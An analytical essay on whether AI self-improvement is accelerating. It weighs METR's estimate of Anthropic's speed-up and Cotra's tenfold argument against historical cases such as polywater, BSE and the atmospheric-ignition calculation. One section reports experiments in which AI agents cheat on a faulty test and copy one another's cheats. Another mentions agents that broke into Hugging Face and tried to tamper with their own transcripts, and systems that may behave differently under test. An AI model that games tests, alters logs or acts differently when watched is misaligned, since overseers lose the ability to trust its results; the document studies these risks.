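| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index before adding the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| The index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

An acceleration of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The 95 per cent interval allows for chance variation in the scores but assumes that the method is right. Changing the method gives a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean that progress hardly accelerated.

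METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including those rivals could hide a real acceleration. The first explanation would make the higher figure too high and the second would make 1.4 too low, so 1.4 is a good reason to doubt the higher figure but not necessarily a better estimate.

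Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, says that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the newest internal models rule out this less dramatic interpretation. Outsiders cannot test those models, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's access to them was limited.

#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

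METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, does not explain the change.

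But METR compared one company's progress before and after a date, and had no similar company working without AI to compare it with. Anthropic may also have found better training methods or hired better people at about the same time. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. The 2025 trial could identify a cause because METR decided at random when programmers used AI, but it studied individual tasks, and a whole company's progress is hard to randomise.

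Two other facts make the estimate more believable. First, some well-placed forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, so METR's result is hard to dismiss as researchers finding what they expected. Second, Anthropic's own estimates were close. The company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

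METR provides the best evidence so far that companies can build a feedback loop with a noticeable effect. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

#### A faster pace or a rising one

The scores don't yet show whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. If AI has given Anthropic a one-off boost, a graph of its progress would bend once and then follow a steeper straight line. If the acceleration is self-sustaining, the line would keep getting steeper even if staff and compute stopped growing. One year of scores after the bend is too little to tell the two apart, and Anthropic's staff and compute kept growing.

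METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence that nothing will stop the loop in time, but a bottleneck may be hard to see before a company reaches it.

The assessment also doesn't show how far the gains carry over to useful work, because the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. METR's *Notes* describe a check on one popular benchmark, in which AI agents fix faults in real software. About half of recent agents' fixes that passed the automated tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Doubling the rate at which models pass tests might therefore mean a smaller increase in useful work.

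### Cotra's tenfold estimate

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
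2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After months at the higher pace, the necessary speed-up may have reached about tenfold.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up here to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers.

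The first two steps are easy to test with other inputs. Let *k* be the overall speed-up that AI causes, and *r* the ratio of training compute's old growth rate to software's. Software must then improve *k* + *r*(*k* − 1) times as fast as before. If labour's share of research is *β*, the researchers must speed up by a factor of [*k* + *r*(*k* − 1)]^(1/*β*). The table leaves out the third step, which would raise every figure in the last column.

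| Overall speed-up from AI (*k*) | Compute growth relative to software (*r*) | Labour's share (*β*) | Software speed-up | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.72 (80 per cent of the rise to 1.9) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 1.32 (80 per cent of the rise to 1.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 |

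Cotra is right about the direction in every row, but the speed-up varies tenfold in size. The size depends most on labour's share of research, which nobody has measured well. Under the second row's assumptions, Kwa's 2.5-fold gain in mid-2026 implies an overall speed-up of about 1.4. That is lower than METR's main estimate, but Kwa assumed that AI helps only with programming, and the models have improved since then.

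Her formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. In the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two models, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments, so no speed-up of the researchers could have doubled the pace. If AI did cause most of the acceleration, that is evidence against the pessimistic model. But AI might also have helped in ways other than speeding up labour, for instance by choosing experiments that waste less compute, in which case researchers would not need to be ten times as fast.

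A further assumption is that the index still measures the same thing. If Anthropic has become better at training models for tasks that a computer can check, the models' scores could rise twice as fast while their general ability rises more slowly.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold from the company's internal models, and Cotra finds this encouraging for her estimate. The support is weak because self-reports have misled researchers before and her range is wide enough to fit many other figures.

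Her boldest conclusion is that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the third step of her argument, a constant tenfold speed-up would not keep progress at double its old pace for long, because ideas get harder to find. AI would have to speed up the researchers more and more just to maintain that pace, and even more to increase it. The forecast therefore depends on how much each improvement in the models adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for that gain at about 15 per cent per index point, but METR's public figures don't include the gain itself.

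### Less dramatic readings

Progress can speed up because people discover a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to each of four measures of capability and tests how well they predict data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models came from a change in how people trained AI, and such a change may not happen again. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone cannot explain a further speed-up after October 2025.

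Published experiments on self-improving systems support a more cautious view than METR's. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that generate their own training data, revise their own programs or run their own experiments. Some keep useful changes, and a few, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change. The survey concludes that existing studies do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". One of the main obstacles is feedback, because a system that cannot tell whether a change has helped cannot reliably build on it.

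The survey and METR's assessment are compatible. The published studies mostly test systems that improve themselves in a narrow setting, while METR studied a company in which people and AI work together with enormous resources. The survey also appeared in September, before METR's report, and was written without access to Anthropic's private data. It shows that scientists have not publicly demonstrated the strong version of the loop, but it does not rule out that the loop exists.

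#### What researchers say

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought experts together in July 2025 to discuss the automation of AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The experts disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but the report still treats automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

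One Anthropic employee says that people have the ideas and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Another thinks people are still better at seeing the bigger picture. One engineer reports not having written any code for about five months, and another employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". Anthropic chose these remarks for publication, so they may not be typical.

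Interviews like these, and the about fifteen that METR conducted, help identify bottlenecks in the work but are much less useful for measuring how much AI speeds it up. Researchers can see which of their tasks AI has taken over, but not how fast the company would have progressed without it.

#### Running out of tests

Models are becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Anthropic cites about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the figure was at least 16 hours, because it had too few harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models from 20 November, also warns that progress has become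 more difficult to track. If a self-improvement loop did pass its threshold, researchers might by then have no tests that could detect it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The spread of cheating among AI agents is another self-propagating process, and it is much easier to measure. Vaid (2026) studied it in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or break its instructions by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer on purpose.

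Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's work. Of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In many of the experiments Vaid changed only one detail, which makes the causes unusually clear. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated anyway. Rejection discouraged the agents, but they could still learn from the record how to cheat.

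Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

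Even here, the growth curve does not directly give a reproduction number. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, so 11 per cent is about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the first cheats must have had another origin. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted some of them. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did with an empty record. Attributing every new case to copying would therefore overestimate how contagious cheating was.

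The spread also had limits. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12 per cent instead of 30. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The habit lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. Passing the work to a fresh agent with only written notes removed most of the difference.

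Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating would not have spread among its copies under these conditions. This may not hold under others, because in another study cited by Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The experiments directly confirm that cheating can start without anyone planting it and that it spreads between agents. Early warnings worked well, so the experiments do not show that cheating is unstoppable. They also tested only programming problems with a faulty test, so they do not establish how far cheating would spread in ordinary work.

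The results affect how to read the other measurements, though they are not evidence that AI capability will run away. If agents that do AI research learn from each other how to pass tests without solving the problem, benchmark scores could rise faster than real ability. That would make the feedback loop look stronger than it is and the agents harder to supervise.

Vaid's method could also help measure self-improvement. Anthropic could give randomly chosen research projects an older model and record how much more slowly they progressed. Its employees would find it harder to drop out than METR's volunteers did, though they might dislike the experiment just as much.

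## What the historical cases share and where AI differs

No experiment has yet shown whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself, so people on both sides argue from history. Doubters can cite polywater, and people who fear a runaway can cite mad cow disease. The table shows what was known about each case when people had to judge the danger.

| Case | Known to exist? | Mechanism understood? | Had nature tested it? | Cheap to test? | Who gained from going ahead? | Cost of stopping |
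|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater, 1969 | Samples existed, but chemists disputed what they were | No | Yes, wherever damp air met quartz | Yes | Chemists and their funders | Almost nothing |
| Strangelets, 1999 | No | In theory | Partly, through cosmic rays | No | Physicists and their laboratories | The collider's research |
| Vacuum decay, 1999 | No | In theory, in detail | Yes, but nobody would survive a bad result | No | Physicists and their laboratories | The collider's research |
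| Prions in cattle, 1989 | The disease, yes; biologists disputed the agent | No | Apparently, through centuries of eating sheep | No, experiments took months or years | Farmers, feed and meat companies | Some feed and offal at first, millions of cattle later |
| Self-improving AI, 2026 | A feedback loop, yes; a runaway, no | Partly | No | Partly, inside AI companies | AI companies, investors and users | Delayed benefits and ground lost to rivals |

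Prions are the only historical case here that killed people, and they stand out in the first column because animals were already dying. Four past cases are too few to turn that into a rule. If the answers in all six columns were coin tosses, at least one column would separate prions from the other three cases 55 per cent of the time.

How well scientists understood a mechanism was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. Physicists can calculate the critical size of a vacuum bubble, though nobody has ever seen one, while cattle were dying of BSE before biologists agreed on what caused it. Whether people had a stake in the outcome was no better a guide to whether they were right. Physicists wanted their colliders to run and were probably right that the machines were safe. Britain's agriculture ministry wanted to protect the beef industry and was wrong that beef was safe. A stake is a good reason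 to check someone's argument, but it does not show that the argument is false.

### Partial tests of self-improvement

Physicists could count cosmic-ray collisions to assess the risk from strangelets and vacuum decay, but there is no natural record of self-improving machines. People have proposed human evolution, science and economic growth as substitutes. Each is useful only to the extent that the thing being improved also does the improving.

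In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that progress in our ancestors' brains would have sped up if those brains had been redesigning themselves. Natural selection kept improving them, with no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last, even though selection is blind and did not become more effective as brains improved.

The record of human brain evolution is evidence about how quickly improvements get harder to find, but not about how much a better mind speeds up the search, because no early human redesigned a brain. Even the evidence about difficulty is weak. Fossils and stone tools are crude measures of intelligence, and Yudkowsky grants that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which could have hidden the growing difficulty. Observer selection is also a problem, because if brains had stopped improving early, no one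 would be here to study the fossils. And the record ends with human brains, so it cannot settle how hard further improvement is.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares AI that rewrites its own code to genetic evolution, and makes similar comparisons for learning from data and for division of labour among many systems. These comparisons may help forecasters notice routes to AI self-improvement they would otherwise miss, but they don't show how fast it would happen, because a human generation takes decades and an AI generation takes months.

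#### Science

Science is a closer match to self-improving AI because it improves its own tools, but Chollet argues in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that its progress has not been explosive. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold in 50 years. Yet he thinks physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

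Chollet explains this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each spends 100 units of effort on the best discoveries left. On average, the first achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He calls this an exponential decline and concludes that a self-improving AI would slow almost to a halt.

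But if the decline were exponential, a first drop from 801 to 310 would leave the third researcher with only 120 points. In the simulation, total impact grows roughly with the square root of total effort until about two-thirds of the available impact is used up. Under that rule, the first three researchers would earn 816, 338 and 260 points, close to Chollet's results. If research speed rose in proportion to total impact, progress would continue at a steady pace until that point. For the percentage growth rate to rise, each 1 per cent gain in impact would have to speed up research by more than 2 per cent. The simulation therefore gives some reason to doubt an explosion, but it does not support Chollet's prediction that progress would soon stall. He also did not base the random values on any data.

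Yudkowsky agrees that adding scientists has done little to speed up science, but he mostly blames human limitations. Scientists need years of schooling and share ideas slowly, whereas a company can copy a trained AI. He cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion, which considerably weakens the example. The history of science fits his explanation, but it also fits the view that discoveries must build on one another in sequence. AI might avoid the bottleneck if it lies in human organisation, but extra copies would help much less if discoveries must come in sequence.

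Game-playing programs provide a small artificial test. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human, without using the knowledge people had built up over centuries. But it got better at playing Go, not at designing Go programs, and it could use the rules to determine exactly which games it had won.

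#### Economic growth

Economic growth may be the best precedent, because for much of history more people had more ideas, which raised output and supported still more people. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy. If that trend had continued, growth would have become infinite early this century.

Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that economic growth has accelerated continuously in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book, and a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. A commenter on the essay accepts that the early data are very noisy, but argues that the more reliable figures since 1500 look like continuous acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note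 on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

It is clearer why the loop weakened. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that women in most of the world now have fewer children while living standards are higher, so extra output no longer leads to as many extra people. That link weakened long before the loop reached any physical limit. AI companies could restore it by spending their revenue on computers that run more automated researchers, though another link might then fail.

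Computer chips have also helped engineers design better chips without causing runaway improvement. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it can replace people in a growing share of the work. They estimate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated research workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

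*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the lack of a precedent as evidence against an intelligence explosion, which it describes as a hypothesis that has gone sixty years without empirical validation. That argument has some force against claims that a runaway has already been observed. But for most of those sixty years, no AI system could do useful research, so the hypothesis went untested. The paper also predates most of the 2026 measurements.

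### Watching a process that people want

Researchers can observe the early stages of AI self-improvement, whereas a dangerous strangelet would give no useful warning. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. Forecasters can revise their estimates as they get new figures like these, as epidemiologists did with variant CJD.

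However, early growth is limited evidence about later growth. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He recommends also tracking how the elasticities change and how short each cycle of improvement could become. The research roadmap *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a larger gain in one generation of AI does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

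AI companies are trying to automate AI research, whereas nobody at Brookhaven was trying to make a strangelet. If strangelets are hard to make, a collider is unlikely to make one by accident. When something slows AI research, well-funded teams try to fix it, so past failures are weaker evidence that future attempts will fail. Effort does not guarantee success, since the Pentagon paid a firm to mass-produce polywater, which did not exist. But people who build a feedback loop deliberately can add measurements and stopping points from the start, which nobody did for the loop that spread BSE.

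AI systems may also respond to being observed, which prions and strangelets do not. Chan and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. If a system can recognise a test and change its behaviour, even many tests that find no problem could be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The Hugging Face incident does not show that any model has hidden its research ability. But people's responses to AI have already made it harder to measure, as when METR's volunteers refused to work without it.

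### What an analogy can prove

An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they probably share another feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that calling such a conclusion "plausible" can mean either that it has some probability of being true or only that it deserves investigation.

Two of the encyclopedia's examples show that some analogies are much stronger than others. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noticed that there is no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravity inside a hollow sphere of matter. He correctly suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with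 the square of distance. Priestley's analogy was stronger because the inverse-square law explains why there is no force inside the sphere, while Reid had no comparable reason to think that moons or rotation produce life.

Many similarities between AI and the older cases are more like the ones Reid cited. Alarming headlines, a novel that anticipated the danger and eminent people on both sides have no bearing on whether a feedback loop exceeds its threshold, but a shared bottleneck would. In a review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran notes that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and that people typically use them when they don't understand a subject well enough for anything stronger.

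Historical cases can still refute sweeping claims. A self-propagating mechanism can be real even when most experts doubt it, as happened with prions, and respected laboratories can report one that does not exist, such as polywater.

### The reference-class problem

People often estimate an event's probability from how often similar events have happened. But every event belongs to many groups of similar events, called "reference classes", which can give different estimates. The philosopher Alan Hajek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that probabilities are always conditional on something. He concedes that this doesn't solve the practical problem of deciding which class to use.

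Self-improving AI fits all four descriptions in the next table. The last column uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count so that a small sample never gives an estimate of 0 or 100 per cent.

| Description | Historical cases that fit | How many did serious harm | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some scientists took the warning seriously | All four | 1 of 4 | 33% |
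| The process had not yet done serious harm | Polywater, strangelets, vacuum decay | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Something was there to study, but experts disputed what it was | Polywater, prions | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| A feedback loop was already at work | Prions | 1 of 1 | 67% |

The estimate ranges from 20 to 67 per cent depending only on the description. These figures can't be used as forecasts because the four cases are famous examples rather than a random sample of warnings.

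Forecasters have the same trouble with AI. According to Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares the arrival of superhuman AI to the steady improvement of computer chips, while Hanson compares it to the beginnings of farming and industry. An online commenter grouped the belief that superhuman AI will arrive with beliefs in "the coming of a new world", which have never come true.

Hanson defends such comparisons because errors build up quickly when people reason about the details of an unfamiliar future. Yudkowsky replies that comparisons work well for a new software project that resembles earlier ones, but poorly for something that differs from past cases more than those cases differ from each other. He adds that a trend can change when its causes do. For example, chips improved at a certain pace with human engineers, but that pace would probably change if the engineers thought a million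 times as fast.

*Multitudinous outside views*, by an experienced forecaster, recommends using several reference classes. This shows where the classes lead to different estimates, but a forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each one. That depends on which similarities affect the outcome, and a list of past cases is not enough to determine this.

People who disagree about causes can at least look for evidence that would change their minds. The historical cases suggest several questions to ask:

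- Could something ordinary explain the observation? With polywater it was contamination, and with Anthropic's acceleration it might partly be better training methods or new staff.
- Does a reassuring precedent share the feature that matters? Scrapie was a poor guide to BSE because the two diseases could infect different species. The steady pace of science may be a poor guide to AI because nobody can copy a human scientist.
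- What would make the people in charge change their minds? British officials kept reassuring the public for almost six years after a cat caught a disease like BSE. AI companies could say in advance which results would make them slow down.
- Would the evidence look different if the danger were real? No living observer could find a vacuum bubble in their past, however common bubbles were. An AI system that recognises safety tests might pass them whether or not it was dangerous.

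## Whether AI developers can make a safety argument like the physicists'

The tests AI companies run can find a danger, but a decision to go ahead needs an argument that the danger is absent. Physicists had to make such an argument for the atomic bomb. Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air react, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. His colleagues worked on the problem during the war, but the best-known calculation, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, the year after the first explosions.

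### Igniting the atmosphere

A nuclear fire in the air could spread only if each newly heated region produced energy faster than it lost energy. The three physicists compared the two rates at every temperature a bomb might cause.

The gains would come from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how often such collisions cause a reaction, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every direct hit between two nuclei would cause a reaction, which gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The measured target area for neutrons striking nitrogen was at most about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that each collision would release 17.7 million electronvolts, as much as any likely reaction could, and that all the energy would stay where it was produced.

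The main energy loss would come from fast electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes.

The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Even at that temperature, the reactions would replace only about 0.6 units of energy for every unit lost, so the critical condition was not met.

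Reaching that temperature would also have been extremely hard. The heated ball of air would need a radius of about 57 metres to retain enough of its energy, and heating it would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material. The first bombs each fissioned about a kilogram. Even if someone heated the air that much, the escaping radiation would take more and more energy from the electrons on its way out, which should stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

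The physicists acknowledged that they lacked good measurements of the nitrogen reaction and could not exclude some more complicated way of burning that their equations left out. They also warned that a fire that died out after a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide, so ruling out a runaway reaction would not be enough to show safety. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

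Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, remembered a firmer result. In a 1991 interview, quoted on Physics Forums by undefined314, he said that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". The two accounts can be reconciled because the narrow margin of 1.6 applied only at temperatures that no planned bomb could reach, and the margin was far wider for the bombs being built.

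#### Compton's odds

Arthur Compton, who ran the wartime Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor, supposedly set a limit on the acceptable risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Some later retellings give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe denied that there had ever been a chance of igniting the atmosphere.

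Nobody can derive either figure from the 1946 calculation, because it contains no probabilities. A safety factor of 1.6 means the true gains would have to be 60 per cent higher than the estimate before the air could burn. To turn that into odds, someone has to judge how likely an error of that size is. Compton may have made such a judgement, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

### A Compton constant for AI

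Max Tegmark, the physicist who worked with Bostrom on vacuum decay, wants AI companies to calculate the risk from their systems, as Compton did for his. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark did a similar calculation and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He calls the probability that people lose control of such a system the "Compton constant". According to PC Gamer, he thinks it is not enough for a company to say "we feel good about it", and hopes that if several companies agreed on a method, the results would create political pressure to act.

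Tegmark and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, for instance by looking for a flaw that the stronger system has hidden in a program. They measured how the weaker system's chances of success fell as the gap in ability grew. This is evidence about supervision, but the results varied a great deal from game to game, and nobody knows which game most resembles controlling a superhuman AI. The 90 per cent figure also depends on assumptions about how people would supervise such an AI, and it does not estimate the risk from any company's next model.

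One objection is that AI has no laws from which to compute such a figure. Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate an upper limit for the nitrogen reactions because a nucleus has a known size, but nobody can inspect an AI model and calculate a similar limit on what it might do.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the difference is one of degree. It compares the situation to that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, who had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement. They cannot avoid the choice by declining to estimate, because doing nothing also has consequences.

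This is a good reply to a company that refuses to estimate the risk at all. But the difference of degree is large, because the *Challenger* engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, while nobody has seen a superhuman AI escape control. If one expert puts the risk at 90 per cent and another at 1 per cent, averaging the two doesn't resolve their disagreement. The most useful part of Tegmark's proposal may be that a company would have to publish its assumptions along with its estimate, so that other people could dispute them.

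AI developers can also copy a part of the physicists' method that doesn't require estimating a probability. The physicists showed that ignition required a surplus of energy and that this surplus was missing. A developer can try to show that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause a particular disaster. For instance, a system that cannot do useful research without people cannot set off a runaway in AI research by itself.

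However, an argument of this kind soon goes out of date. Nitrogen's properties haven't changed since 1946, but a developer has to repeat its argument for each new model, and it may be working hard to give its models the ability they lack. Unlike nitrogen nuclei, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety argument can be mistaken, whatever risk figure it yields. This is argument failure, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include it in an estimate. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability of catastrophe is

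P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, and the second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that readers see a one in a thousand chance that its argument is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is right adds just under one in a billion to the overall risk. The case where it is wrong adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

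Other inputs give very different results:

| Stated risk | Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | just under 1 in 10 |

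The second row resembles a claim by Michelangelo Mangano, who helped to analyse black holes at the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Replacing one in a billion with a number that small makes no visible difference to the overall risk, because nobody can be that sure of an argument. The last row shows that the correction hardly matters when the stated risk is already high, as with Tegmark's 90 per cent. It matters a lot when a company claims that a risk is negligible.

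#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

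The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 relied on a wrong model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, and this reaction made the explosion much larger. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

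The Bravo explosion was about two to four times as large as predicted. If the ignition calculation had underestimated the energy gained from nitrogen by that much, its narrowest margin would have disappeared. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Bravo designers gave their best estimate while Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated every danger they knew of. But exaggerating the known dangers does not protect against a reaction missing from the model.

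To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. One statistical model suggested that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Retraction is a crude measure, since many errors never lead to a retraction, and many of those that do would not reverse a paper's conclusion. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

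Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument that Dar and colleagues made for RHIC. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far above the risk of two in a billion a year that Dar and colleagues calculated. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case ignored observer selection.

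#### The guessed numbers

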